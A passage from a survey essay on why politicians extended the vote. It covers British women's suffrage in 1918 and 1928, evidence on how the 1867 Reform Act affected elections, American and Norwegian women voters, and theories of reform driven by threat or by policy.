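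Labour and the National Union had trouble agreeing on terms. Labour's leaders didn't want to look as if suffragists had bought them, so the National Union kept control of the money and gave it to individual candidates. It also promised not to attack Liberal MPs with good records on suffrage. Ramsay MacDonald, who led Labour in the Commons, told the suffragists that his party would vote against a reform bill that left women out. But he refused to announce this formally and warned that a few members, perhaps including some miners' MPs, might not vote with the party.

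The Fund allowed women to threaten Liberal seats even though they could not vote. Labour and the Liberals had often avoided running against each other because two candidates would split the anti-Conservative vote. The Fund made it easier for Labour to run against Liberals. It had raised £4,394 by September 1912, and it also supplied experienced speakers and organisers.

At Crewe that summer, a Liberal majority of 1,704 became a Conservative majority of 966, while Labour took 2,485 votes. At Midlothian, a Liberal majority of 3,157 became a Conservative majority of 32. Labour, contesting the seat for the first time, took 2,413 votes, and one party member credited about a thousand of them to the Fund. If at least 33 of those thousand people would otherwise have voted Liberal, the Liberals lost the seat because of the Fund.

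The government's reform bill failed, and the war began before the Fund could fight a general election. Teele's *Ordinary Democratization* (2014) nevertheless treats the agreement as central to women's suffrage in Britain. The governing Liberals saw a disadvantage in reform, so suffragists traded their resources for a promise from Labour, a smaller party, to push for it. Teele's *Militancy shines on the big screen* (2015) explains that the suffragists wanted a commitment that would hold even if Labour became more powerful. Labour did become more powerful when Arthur Henderson, who had helped to negotiate the Fund, joined the wartime coalition cabinet. He lobbied early for women's votes and threatened to resign if the reform excluded them.

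Labour's conference made its commitment in January, three months before the formal negotiations began, so the Fund can't have secured the original promise, though it may have made the promise harder to abandon. But in February 1916 the National Union suspended most of its work for the Fund, and a Labour leader, W. C. Anderson, replied that his party's attitude would not change because it was a matter of principle. Labour's continued support could therefore reflect the agreement, sincere belief or both.

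Labour MPs also declined to insist on including women in 1917, when the government was prepared to pass the rest of its bill without them, as Pugh notes in *Women and the Women's Movement in Britain*. Suffragists had an important ally in the cabinet in Henderson, but Labour never had to choose between women's votes and the larger male electorate it wanted.

### Why the 1918 Act set the age at 30

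The war had moved so many men away from home that Britain needed a new electoral register, and in 1916 a conference of politicians from all parties met under the Speaker of the Commons to agree on reform. Its members voted 15 to 6 to enfranchise some women, but 12 to 10 against equal suffrage. The ten votes may overstate support for equality, because Sir John Simon, a Liberal who favoured women's suffrage, reported that some of its opponents had voted for the widest proposal hoping to wreck a compromise.

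The conference then narrowly chose a plan to admit women who were on the local government register or married to men on it. It added an age limit of 30 or 35, and Parliament settled on 30. To qualify, a woman or her husband had to occupy a home as owner or tenant, or land or premises worth £5 a year. *How the Tories delivered true equal votes for women in 1928* (Baston, 2018) lists teachers in furnished rooms, domestic servants and women who cared for their parents at home among those over 30 who still could not vote.

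Including wives addressed the parties' fears. It enfranchised the working men's wives whom Lloyd George had wanted as voters in 1911, so Liberals and Labour no longer faced a new electorate made up mainly of women with their own property. According to Pugh, Conservatives had objected more to the new voters' class than to their sex. Once they had accepted votes for nearly all working men, they had little to lose by adding the men's wives, whom they expected to vote like their husbands or lean slightly Conservative.

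The new terms seem to have mattered more than any change in MPs' opinions. Pugh compares the June 1917 Commons vote on the women's clause, which passed by 387 to 57, with the vote on the Conciliation Bill of 1911. Of the 194 MPs who voted both times, 18 switched to supporting women's suffrage and four switched to opposing it. Walter Long, a Conservative minister and longtime opponent of women's suffrage, supported the compromise, but his private letters show that he still disliked votes for women and accepted a limited reform to avoid one he considered worse.

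The age limit had a different purpose. Women outnumbered men in the adult population, and many politicians did not want them to outnumber men among voters. Suffragists knew this, and at a meeting at Simon's house in December 1916 they discussed how to deal with the "excess of women over men". Millicent Fawcett, the National Union's president, recorded a general agreement that a higher voting age was "the least objectionable way of reducing the number of women". In Britain, as in Norway, a suffragist helped to choose the limit because she thought no reform would pass without it.

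The wish to avoid a female majority explains why there was an age limit, but not why it was so high. The Act enfranchised about 8.5 million women, who made up 39.6 percent of the electorate, and men still outnumbered them by 4.4 million. A lower limit could have admitted many more women without giving them a majority. Pugh suggests that politicians also felt safer with women over 30, who were more likely to be married and less likely to try to keep jobs in industry. The limit excluded many of the young single women who had worked in munitions factories, even though politicians praised women's war work when explaining their support for reform.

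Party advantage is a weaker explanation for the age limit. The parties had argued for years about whether propertied women or working men's wives would help their opponents, but Pugh's account of the 1918 decision includes no similar forecast about women in their twenties. The limit also came from an all-party conference, where each party would have resisted a rule it expected to help its rivals.

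### Why the Conservatives made the terms equal

In the 1924 election campaign, the Conservative leader, Stanley Baldwin, said that his party favoured equal political rights for men and women, but he did not commit to a date. In February 1925 his home secretary, William Joynson-Hicks, told the Commons that men and women would vote at the same age at the next election. This went further than the Cabinet had agreed, and Baston thinks Joynson-Hicks may have had a few drinks. Winston Churchill and Lord Birkenhead objected strongly, but the Cabinet decided to stand by the statement.

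Campaigners made it harder for ministers to delay. MPs introduced twelve private bills for equal suffrage between 1919 and 1927, and in March 1927 the Conservative MP Nancy Astor and two leading feminists, Lady Rhondda and Eleanor Rathbone, took a deputation to Baldwin. The government announced its own bill five weeks later. In *Representation of the People (Equal Franchise) Act 1928*, Takayanagi (2024) considers the reform a great victory for feminist organisations and the early women MPs.

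Some politicians wanted to set the voting age at 25 for everyone, which would have kept the promise of equality while admitting fewer young women. But it would have taken the vote from men in their early twenties. Baston argues that the government's delay made it too late to disfranchise men who expected to vote in 1929.

According to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People*, Joynson-Hicks said when presenting the bill in March 1928 that the 1918 age limit had been "a purely artificial restriction" to stop political power from passing from men to women. He had a motive for saying so, since he wanted to show that younger women had never been thought unfit to vote, but his explanation agrees with what Fawcett wrote in 1916. His bill would turn a male majority of about three million into a female majority of about two million.

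He also gave the House rounded figures for the women it would admit, to answer critics who complained about votes for "flappers", or frivolous young women.

| New women voters | Number |
|---|---|
| Over 30 | 1,800,000 |
| Married, aged 21 to 30 | 1,700,000 |
| Single and employed, aged 21 to 30 | 1,477,000 |
| Single and not employed, aged 25 to 30 | 175,000 |
| Single and not employed, aged 21 to 25 | 216,000 |

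Joynson-Hicks made one clear appeal to party interest when he said that the Conservatives had not suffered from the 13 million voters added in 1918. Sir Charles Oman, an MP, immediately asked whether Parliament had enfranchised them because it expected them to vote Conservative. Joynson-Hicks's remark shows that Conservatives had become less afraid of a large electorate, but it isn't a forecast of how the new women voters would vote. More than a quarter of these women were single and had jobs, and they were not an obvious choice for a party looking only for safe supporters.

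Conservatives also disagreed about whether the bill would help them. It passed its second reading by 387 votes to 10, and all ten opponents were Conservatives. Papers Past's *Ten Opponents* reports that one of them, Esmond Harmsworth, called it "a snare for the Conservatives". Opponents argued that the change was pointless because women would not vote as a bloc, but also that it was dangerous because they would.

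The government had more to lose by refusing equal suffrage. Over nine million women could already vote, and Baldwin would have had to ask for their support after breaking a public promise. Labour also supported it and might have passed it later on its own terms. This is McConnaughy's programmatic logic, in which pressure from existing voters matters more than the expected votes of new ones. Baston says Joynson-Hicks also seems to have sincerely believed in the reform.

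The Conservatives did protect one likely advantage. The opposition wanted to abolish the second votes that some people had for occupying business premises. The Act kept these votes and let husbands and wives claim them through each other's businesses, which the government expected to add about 200,000 second votes. People with a second vote would make up only about 1.5 percent of the electorate, but they were business owners and their families, and the Conservatives had good reason to expect their support.

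## Whether the new voters voted as the parties expected

The Conservatives lost the first election under their own Reform Act, in 1868, winning 271 seats to the Liberals' 387. In 1874, with almost the same franchise, they won 350 seats and their first majority in more than thirty years. The Liberals still received more votes, but national totals are a poor guide to support in this period because nobody voted in constituencies where only one party stood.

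Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the 1867 Reform Act effectively guaranteed the Conservatives' defeat in 1868 by adding so many voters in the towns. We cannot tell from the national results whether they are right, because the Liberals might have won just as easily with the old electorate.

### A comparison of 113 boroughs

Berlinski and Dewan tested the claim by comparing boroughs where the Act added many voters with boroughs where it added few. They used 113 boroughs in England, Wales and Scotland whose boundaries and number of MPs did not change between 1859 and 1874, so redistribution could not explain any change in the results. The increase in the electorate in these boroughs ranged from almost nothing to about sevenfold.

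The table gives averages for the 113 boroughs. The Liberal share of the vote covers only boroughs where a vote was held. The Conservative row is the total number of candidates minus the Liberal ones.

| | 1859 | 1865 | 1868 | 1874 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 2,418 | 2,628 | 5,715 | 6,586 |
| Liberal share of seats | 69% | 73% | 77% | 57% |
| Liberal share of the vote | 68% | 63% | 66% | 55% |
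| Uncontested seats | 52% | 37% | 23% | 13% |
| Liberal candidates per seat | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Conservative candidates per seat | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The Liberals' share of seats rose by four points in 1868, when the electorate more than doubled. It then fell by 20 points in 1874, although the electorate had grown by only 15 percent since 1868. Opinion could evidently shift a lot without a large change in the electorate, so Berlinski and Dewan had to separate the effect of the new voters from the national swing.

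Suppose the Liberals gain four points in a borough where the electorate doubles, and also gain four points in a borough where it stays the same. New voters can't explain the second gain, so they probably don't explain the first. If the Liberals gain nine points in the first borough and four in the second, the extra five may have come from the new voters. The study applies this reasoning to all the boroughs at once with the equation

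ΔY = α + β Δlog R + γ Δlog P + error

where ΔY is the change in some result between 1865 and 1868, R is the number of registered voters and P is the population. The term α captures whatever change all the boroughs had in common. Doubling the electorate raises log R by 0.693, so it changes the result by 0.693β. For the share of uncontested seats, β is −0.312, which means that doubling the electorate cut uncontested seats by about 22 percentage points.

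The next table gives the effect of doubling the electorate on five outcomes, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Result | Effect of doubling the electorate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested seats | −22 points | −40 to −4 |
| Liberal candidates per seat | +0.28 | +0.09 to +0.47 |
| Liberal share of seats | −4 points | −20 to +13 |
| Liberal share of the vote | +4 points | −5 to +13 |
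| Turnout | −7 points | −14 to +1 |

More voters brought more contested elections, and the Liberals supplied nearly all the additional candidates. But there is no clear evidence that the Liberals won more votes or seats where the electorate grew most, as would be expected if the new voters had caused their victory in 1868. Berlinski and Dewan conclude that the result was incidental to the reform, a view they kept in the published version, *The political consequences of franchise extension* (2011).

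That conclusion is a little stronger than the estimates allow. The intervals include a Liberal gain of 13 points from doubling the electorate, which would have decided many seats. In one check, Berlinski and Dewan predicted each borough's growth from its electorate in 1832 and its population in 1861, to guard against errors in the registers and against officials who might have kept numbers down where the Liberals were gaining. The estimated effect on the Liberal vote then rose to about 15 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. The study is good evidence that nobody has shown the Act caused the Conservative defeat, but weaker evidence that the Act had no effect.

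Berlinski and Dewan repeated the analysis using changes from 1865 to 1874, by which time voters had a secret ballot. This comparison was more precise, and the estimated effect on the Liberal vote was almost exactly zero, give or take eight points.

### New voters who resembled the old ones

If new voters had no effect on the Liberals' share of the vote, they must have divided between the parties much as existing voters did. Most existing voters in these boroughs were Liberals. Suppose a borough's 1,000 voters prefer the Liberals by 630 to 370, and the Act adds another 1,000 who divide the same way. The Liberal majority doubles from 260 to 520, but the Liberals only keep a seat they already had. In a borough where the Conservatives lead by 550 to 450, adding 1,000 voters who divide as the existing ones do leaves the Conservatives ahead by 1,100 to 900.

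The Act could therefore enfranchise many Liberals without the Conservatives losing many boroughs. It would do the party serious damage there only if the new voters were noticeably more Liberal than the old ones. The results in 1868 depended little on how many poor men had gained the vote. This would have surprised Lord Cranborne, who resigned from the cabinet because the bill would enfranchise so many of them, as well as anyone who expected working men to reward the Conservatives for giving them the vote.

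Some Conservatives had also reassured themselves that these men would not bother to vote, and they were partly right. If a borough's electorate doubled and overall turnout fell from 73 to 66 percent, while its original voters turned out at the same rate as before, then about 59 percent of the newcomers voted. This figure excludes men who qualified but never got onto the register.

The study doesn't show what Disraeli expected. He may have thought that the new voters would do his party no harm, as the results suggest, or he may have expected them to be Liberals and accepted the risk in order to win the session. But the study does weaken Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about his motives, which assumes that any politician could see that the new voters in the towns would hurt the Conservatives. That assumption is harder to defend when the harm is so difficult to detect even in the election results.

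The method also can't test whether Disraeli achieved the larger aim Saunders attributes to him, making the Conservatives look like a national and popular party. If the Act improved the party's reputation among existing voters everywhere, it would have done so about equally in boroughs with many new voters and boroughs with few, and the equation would count the improvement as part of the national swing. The study also provides little evidence about the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, because only twelve of the counties it could use had contests in both 1865 and 1868.

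### American women and conservative congressmen

Mona Morgan-Collins used a similar method to study American women in *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups* (2021). The Nineteenth Amendment suits such a test because it applied to every state, including those whose politicians had refused to enfranchise women. When states choose for themselves, the ones that adopt suffrage may be those where the governing party expects to gain, which makes it hard to separate the reform's effects from the reasons for it.

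Morgan-Collins studied counties in states where women could vote for Congress for the first time in 1920. Women made up 45 to 50 percent of adults in most of these counties, but the full range was 33 to 55 percent. If women voted differently from men, support for sitting members of Congress should have changed more between 1918 and 1920 in counties where women were a larger share of adults.

She did not expect women to prefer one party. Women's organisations campaigned for child welfare, better working conditions and other progressive causes that had supporters and opponents in both parties. She therefore scored each incumbent by the percentage of progressive bills he had voted for in the previous Congress. She also separated the states with the strongest suffrage organisations, roughly the top third by membership per head, from the rest.

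In the states with strong organisations, each additional percentage point of women in a county changed an incumbent's vote by about

−0.035 + 0.015 × (score − average score)

percentage points. For an incumbent whose score was 12 points below average, this comes to −0.215, so he did about 2.2 points worse in a county with ten percentage points more women. An incumbent 30 points below average did nearly five points worse. In the other states, Morgan-Collins found no clear relationship between women's share of the population and the fortunes of conservatives.

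About a third of incumbents in the strong-movement states lost votes in this way. The losses affected both parties and lasted at least until the second election after suffrage. Only five incumbents in competitive contests in those states failed to win re-election, but losing votes may have been enough to make the others more careful.

Other researchers, whose work Morgan-Collins summarises, estimate that women's party preferences were close to men's nationally and varied with local conditions. Party managers would therefore have learned little by trying to predict whether women as a group would vote Republican or Democratic. Morgan-Collins's own results suggest that women could still vote together on particular issues if someone organised them.

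Women also did little to reward progressive incumbents, who gained no clear advantage in counties with more women. When Morgan-Collins looked at individual bills, she found that incumbents lost votes if they had failed to support a federal Women's Bureau or higher pensions for veterans and their dependants. Whether they had voted for women's suffrage made no clear difference.

These findings partly support Teele's view that a strong movement could organise women's votes after the reform. However, Teele expects politicians to support suffrage because they hope to gain from it, whereas the visible effect in 1920 was that conservatives lost. Morgan-Collins suggests that progressives may have wanted women's votes mainly as a check on conservatives.

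The weakest part of the study is its cut-off between strong and weak suffrage movements. Morgan-Collins tried several and used the first that produced substantial and statistically significant results, which makes a chance finding more likely. Suffragists may also have recruited more members in places where women were already progressive, as she acknowledges. But the pattern is absent from the elections just before suffrage, as it should be if the new women voters caused it. In Illinois, which counted men's and women's ballots separately in 1916, she found no sign that men had changed their votes or turnout where more women could vote.

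The effect depended on continued organisation. In an earlier version of the study, Morgan-Collins (2018) reports that women's groups gave up their electoral strategy after 1924 and that women then became less able to act together against unresponsive incumbents. By 1929 Congress had ended a federal programme for mothers and infants that women's groups had won soon after suffrage.

### How many women voted

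Women's turnout was another source of error. Overall turnout grew less between 1918 and 1920 in the American counties with more women, which implies that women voted less often than men. The shortfall was nearly twice as large in states with weak suffrage organisations.

In *Bringing in the New Votes* (2023), Morgan-Collins examines when women voted nearly as often as men. Voting was harder for women. Many had to find childcare, some feared cancelling out a husband's vote, and American registration rules discouraged women more than men. Poll taxes kept up to four million women in the American South from voting.

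She models these obstacles as a cost. Each person votes if the reasons to do so, such as a close contest or a visit from a party worker, outweigh the cost, which is somewhat higher for women on average. To see what follows, suppose costs follow a bell curve in each sex, and women's average is half a standard deviation above men's. As elections become more important to people, turnout changes like this:

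| Incentive to vote | Men voting | Women voting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 7% | 9 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Strong | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| Very strong | 96% | 89% | 7 points |

When few people care about an election, hardly anyone votes and the gap between men's and women's turnout is small. A moderate incentive to vote brings out many more men than women. Once most men are voting, most nonvoters are women, so any further incentive adds more women than men.

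Norway recorded turnout separately for each sex, and the gap between men and women was widest where men's turnout was moderate. Each district elected one member until 1918, and in those elections the gap was between two and three points wider, depending on the year, for every ten points added to the winning margin. On these figures, women's turnout would have trailed men's by about eight to thirteen points more in a district won by 40 points than in an evenly divided one.

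National turnout is therefore a misleading guide for a party worried about losing, because its result depends on the closest seats, where women voted at rates nearer to men's. A party that counted on women to stay at home would be most mistaken in those seats. The gap between men's and women's turnout narrowed in close seats whether or not a Conservative was one of the two leading candidates, so Norwegian women were not simply turning out to support the Conservatives.

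After Norway introduced proportional representation, which it first used in 1921, the closeness of the contest in a district no longer affected the turnout gap between men and women. Seats now depended on votes from the whole district, and the gap was narrower in towns and villages where one party dominated. Morgan-Collins thinks parties could get more votes for their effort there, because each person they persuaded had friends and neighbours who favoured the same party. She found that her results also held in New Zealand, Austria and Sweden. A party with strong local roots could therefore hope to bring out more of its female supporters than its rivals did, even if women overall were evenly divided between the parties.

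### Which parties women's votes helped

In *Re-examining the Gender Gap in the Era of Women's Suffrage*, Teele and Morgan-Collins studied five countries that gave women the vote early: Britain, Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States. They compared places within each country before and after the reform, and found that women's suffrage increased support for Liberal and Labour parties in four of the five.

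Politicians had usually expected something else, commonly that women would be more conservative than men or that wives would copy their husbands and leave each party's share unchanged. Conservative politicians had accepted or designed limited women's suffrage in Norway, Canada and Britain. Women's votes helped Liberal or Labour parties in all but one of the five countries, so they must have done so in at least two of these three.

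Teele and Morgan-Collins suggest that the parties misjudged women's lives when they forecast how women would vote. In the early twentieth century, many women had jobs and married later than women did by mid-century, and socialist parties were growing. These women had reason to want the redistribution that left-wing parties offered. The idea that women were naturally conservative may reflect the middle of the century more than the years when most of these countries gave women the vote.

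The result does not prove that every Liberal who supported the reform was right. Liberal and Labour parties were often rivals, and a British Liberal would have gained little if the women he enfranchised voted Labour. The result also doesn't show how the narrower group of women occupiers whom Lloyd George feared in 1911 would have voted, because Parliament never enfranchised them on their own.

Teele and Morgan-Collins found that the broader belief that women were conservative did badly in most of the five countries they studied, but those five do not include the countries where anticlerical parties most feared women's votes. In Chile, where women voted at separate polling stations, they favoured the Conservatives more than men did. Spain's 1933 results could not show how women had voted. The forecast for these Catholic countries therefore held up in Chile, the only one where the parties could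 check it.

### Why forecasts failed

Suffrage laws enfranchise people by sex, race, age or housing, and people who share one of these traits may disagree about politics. Victorian politicians talked about working men as though they would vote as a class. Berlinski and Dewan cite the historian John Vincent, who examined records of how individuals voted before the secret ballot and found that class did not yet strongly predict their votes. People often voted on local or symbolic issues, and women were an even more varied group.

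The Republicans predicted how Black voters would vote much more accurately, because these voters had an urgent common interest in their freedom and safety, and those in the South had already voted in 1868.

Parties also adapt to a changed electorate. The Liberals responded first to the Reform Act, by running more candidates in 1868. Disraeli then hired John Gorst to organise the Conservatives nationally, with a central office that kept a register of possible candidates. By 1874 the party could contest 63 seats that the Liberals had previously held unopposed, and Conservatives now accounted for most of the increase in candidates where the electorate had expanded. Even an accurate forecast of how the new voters would behave in 1868 would therefore have been little use for predicting the 1874 election, when many more of them had a Conservative candidate to vote for.

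There is less evidence that MPs changed their policies. Berlinski and Dewan looked at a bill to abolish church rates, a local tax for the Church of England that Dissenters resented. Of 100 borough MPs in their sample who voted against abolition in 1866, 38 abstained the next year, but those whose electorates were about to grow most were no more likely to give up their opposition. This was a hard test because the second vote took place in March 1867, two months before the Hodgkinson amendment, when no MP knew how many new voters he would face.

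Several small errors can together cancel a large expected advantage. Suppose a party enfranchises 1,000 people and expects 600 of them to support it, for a gain of 200 votes over its rival. If only half of each side votes, the gain falls to 100. If the rival also wins over 30 of the party's 300 new voters, the gain falls to 40. If 20 of the party's existing voters then switch to the rival in protest, the party gains nothing, even though it correctly expected most of the new voters to prefer it.

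Britain's bill to lower the voting age to 16 could disappoint Labour in a similar way. The party led among 16- and 17-year-olds with 35 percent in Focaldata's *Westminster voting intention* (2025), but Ipsos' *18-34s analysis* (2026) found that by early 2026 its support among adults under 35 had fallen 22 points since the 2024 election, while support for the Greens had risen 18 points. Focaldata estimated that adding the younger voters would raise Labour's national share by only 0.3 points, less than a third of its one-point lead over the Conservatives in YouGov's *Voting intention, 11-12 October 2026* (2026).

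## Electoral calculation compared with threat, policy and principle

Parties often misjudged how new voters would vote, but even a wrong forecast can lead a party to act. To find out how much such forecasts drove reform, researchers have to compare electoral calculation with fear of revolt, the desire for different policies and the belief that exclusion is unjust. Each explanation has different implications for when reform would happen and who would support it.

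| Explanation | What should come before a reform | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral calculation | A party fears defeat and expects to do better under the new rules | Parties act the same way whichever of them stands to gain |
| Threat | Unrest that the elite thinks could succeed | Reform is as common in quiet years as in violent ones |
| Policy | Existing voters want something that politicians won't supply to a small electorate | The voters who would gain from the new policy oppose reform |
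| Principle | Opinions change about who deserves a vote | Politicians support reform only when it suits their party |

### Why an elite might give votes instead of money

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor usually have no chance of overthrowing the rich, but occasionally they do, perhaps after a war or in a slump. The rich can then either tax themselves and give the poor the money, or give the poor the vote. They prefer to give money because they can stop once the danger has passed.

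Suppose 80 percent of households are poor and earn 10 a year, while the rest earn 60. The highest workable tax is 30 percent of every income, and if the proceeds are shared equally, a poor household ends up with 13. A revolution would destroy just over half of the economy, but the poor would own what was left, which would give each poor household 12.

A poor household would rather have 13 every year than revolt, but the rich will pay for this only while they are in danger of revolution. If the danger returns in one year out of five, the household gets 13 this year and an average of 10.6 a year afterwards. If it values each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, this is only as good as a steady 10.8, so it revolts. Giving the poor the vote prevents the revolution because they can then set the tax every year. The rich end up with 48 each instead of 60, but a revolution would have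 left them with nothing.

In the model, the rich could keep the vote to themselves if the danger returned in more than about 63 percent of years, because they would have to pay so often that the poor could count on the money. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski objects that Germany had broad male suffrage from unification, so the explanation works only if those votes counted for little. Acemoglu and Robinson do argue that they did, because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament couldn't appoint ministers. Przeworski also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little.

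The argument also depends on votes being harder to take back than money. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can rescind the vote, because excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties. Yet French conservatives took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after they had gained it in a revolution, and Southern Democrats later disfranchised most Black Americans in their states. The vote may still be harder to take back than money, but how much harder depends on whether the new voters can defend it.

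This model has no parties, because it treats the rich as a single player. It also gives the rich no reason to enfranchise only some of the poor. A partial reform would either give the poor a majority, with the same result as a full one, or leave the rich in control and so guarantee the poor nothing. But Britain passed partial reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson think a version with a middle class could account for gradual extensions. As it stands, the model is much better at explaining why an elite extends the vote than which people it enfranchises.

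### Hyde Park and the 1867 Act

British governments had been introducing reform bills since 1852, so explaining the 1867 Act requires identifying what had changed. Acemoglu and Robinson point to unrest. In the 1850s Lord John Russell argued for enfranchising better-off workers to prevent a revival of radicalism. The historian Stephen Lee, whom they quote, says the Commons was hostile to the idea because it "saw no need for it."

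By 1866 the economy was in a sharp downturn, and two new organisations, the National Reform Union and the Reform League, were campaigning to extend the vote. After the Liberal bill failed, the League called a July meeting in London's Hyde Park. The government closed the park, and the crowd broke down the railings. Acemoglu and Robinson regard the disturbances that followed as the most immediate catalyst of the 1867 Reform Act. They also cite the historian G. R. Searle, who thinks the agitation did much to persuade Derby's ministry to pass "any Reform Bill" as quickly as possible.

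The League met in the park again on 6 May 1867, in defiance of a government ban, and the authorities let it go ahead. Eleven days later Disraeli accepted the Hodgkinson amendment, which gave the vote to about half a million men.

These dates only partly fit the threat explanation. The Liberals had introduced their bill four months before the crowd broke into the park, so the disturbances can't explain why Parliament was debating reform. They might explain why a Conservative government took it up. But when Disraeli suggested doing so to Derby at the end of July, within days of the riot, he mentioned the advantage of hurting Gladstone. The bill he introduced the following March also included a second vote for taxpayers, which seems unlikely to have been meant to calm a crowd of working men.

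The meeting of May 1867 is a better candidate, because the government gave up its most important safeguard soon afterwards. But Disraeli had another reason to give it up, which was to keep the Liberals divided.

The Chartists are a harder case for the threat explanation. They campaigned for universal male suffrage in the 1830s and 1840s, in the largest mass movement of the century, and Parliament gave them nothing. Lizzeri and Persico quote a letter that Prince Albert wrote in April 1848, the day after a great Chartist demonstration had come to little: "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke." A defender of the threat explanation can reasonably answer that the elite must believe a revolt could succeed, and that in 1848 they did not. But a historian then needs evidence of what ministers feared at the time. Otherwise the only way to judge whether a threat was credible is by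 whether reform followed.

### Unrest and the parties

Before the 1832 reform, Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs, while a buyer could get the tiny borough of Gatton, with its seats in Parliament, for £180,000. In *How to Get the Snowball Rolling and Extend the Franchise*, Aidt and Franck studied how MPs for England and Wales voted on the reform bill. They found that the threat of revolution may have persuaded reluctant Whigs, and the patrons who controlled their seats, to support reform, but it seems to have made the Tories more determined to resist.

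The effect of a riot would then depend on who was in Parliament. Suppose unrest wins over one Whig in five and turns one Tory in ten from a supporter into an opponent. In a House with 70 Whigs and 130 Tories, reform gains 14 votes and loses 13, so the riots make almost no difference. In a House with 110 Whigs and 90 Tories, it gains 22 and loses 9. The real House made a similar shift. Tories held 63 percent of English and Welsh seats after the 1830 election, but Whigs held 55 percent after the 1831 election, which the parties fought almost entirely over reform.

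Aidt and Franck also found that ideology was critical and that many MPs voted from self-interest. Many Tories sat for small boroughs that the bill would abolish. Reformers were more likely to come from places with large electorates and contested elections, which suggests they had some popular support. Prosperous places were more likely to elect opponents of reform, contrary to the common idea that economic growth leads to democracy.

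Basu and colleagues point out that a study of one successful reform can exaggerate the importance of whatever happened just before it. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoid this problem by comparing European countries from 1820 to 1938, including years without reform. They measure the threat to each government by counting revolutionary events in other countries, which could encourage radicals at home and alarm those in power.

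One more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform by 75 percent, enough to take a 10 percent chance of reform to about 16 percent.

Aidt and Jensen provide the best evidence that fear of revolution made reform more likely. They control for income, urbanisation, education, war and several other possible causes. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Their evidence doesn't show which parties passed the reforms or who was left out.

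In their model, an elite can also choose repression, and will do so if it would lose less that way than under democracy. This may partly explain why the Chartists failed. Unrest can therefore be real and frightening without leading to reform.

Przeworski's data cover the whole world from the beginning of representative government, and he analyses extensions of the vote to poorer men separately from extensions to women. He concludes that extensions to poorer men were responses to revolutionary threats, and finds support for this in what politicians said at the time. But Aidt and Jensen note that he measures threat by riots and strikes, and tests its effect only for the years after the First World War, when much of Europe had already enfranchised poor men. He also looks mainly at the relationship between threat and reform without controlling for other causes. His statistics exclude countries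 whose regions set different voting rules, such as the United States, and cases in which a government took the vote away.

In a later paper, Przeworski writes that other ways of measuring the threat give the same result. The evidence on extending the vote to poorer men is therefore fairly consistent, although most of it concerns when governments acted.

### Favours and sewers

Lizzeri and Persico's policy explanation does not depend on a threat. In their model, politicians compete for swing voters by promising them personal favours, and loyal voters get nothing. A majority of existing voters can therefore gain from a reform that makes these favours too expensive.

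In a simplified example, a town has 100 voters and £100 to spend. Forty voters always support one party, forty always support the other, and twenty could go either way. A politician can give each swing voter £5 or build sewers worth £1.50 to everybody. Swing voters prefer the £5, so the town gets no sewers.

Now the town enfranchises 300 more people, who divide in the same proportions. The same money would give each of the 80 swing voters only £1.25, so promising sewers wins more votes than promising favours. The original swing voters lose £3.50 each, but the 80 original loyal voters gain £1.50 each and would outvote them to pass the reform. If the sewers were worth only £1 per person, politicians would go on handing out favours after the reform and no existing voter would gain. The model therefore predicts that support for reform will grow as public goods become more valuable.

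In nineteenth-century Britain they became much more valuable. By the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities had fallen to 29 years, and a cholera epidemic in 1831 and 1832 killed 32,000 people. Rich voters could not escape such diseases. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics in London's poor East End spread to the west and killed people there too.

Spending changed roughly as the model predicts. Local councils, which paid for sewers, clean water and paved streets, accounted for 17 percent of government spending in 1790 and 41 percent in 1890. Welfare spending fell from a peak of 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. This fall fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which poor voters use the vote to get money from the rich.

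Those who think reform was meant to change policy can point to what happened to taxes and schooling afterward. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national income in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Przeworski objects that such comparisons assume that whatever followed a reform resulted from it. Researchers choose how long after a reform to measure outcomes based on which figures survive. His objection applies equally to the evidence on sewers. Basu and colleagues accept that public spending changed, but think this was a result of enfranchising people who wanted it, not the reason for enfranchising them.

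The timing of the epidemics also gives the policy explanation little support. The 1832 reform followed a bad outbreak, but the deadliest, which killed 62,000 people in 1848 and 1849, led to no franchise reform. The outbreak of 1866 and 1867 was the smallest of the four, with 14,000 deaths. Lizzeri and Persico could reply that the growth of cities mattered more than any single epidemic.

A stronger test is whether the people who stood to gain wanted reform. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that middle-class voters in the 1860s wanted to share the vote with workers, apart from a few radical MPs from industrial cities. Lord Elcho, one of the Liberals who rebelled against Gladstone's bill, objected that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich." The policy explanation has better evidence for 1832. According to research that Lizzeri and Persico cite, before that reform a man who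 had voted Tory at one election was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next, as he might if he sold his vote to the highest bidder. After the reform, voters were much more loyal to their parties.

Lizzeri and Persico argue that some voters could have supported reform even without unrest, so a fairly small threat might have been enough to persuade the rest. They don't claim that Britain was free of unrest.

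### Women's suffrage without a revolutionary threat

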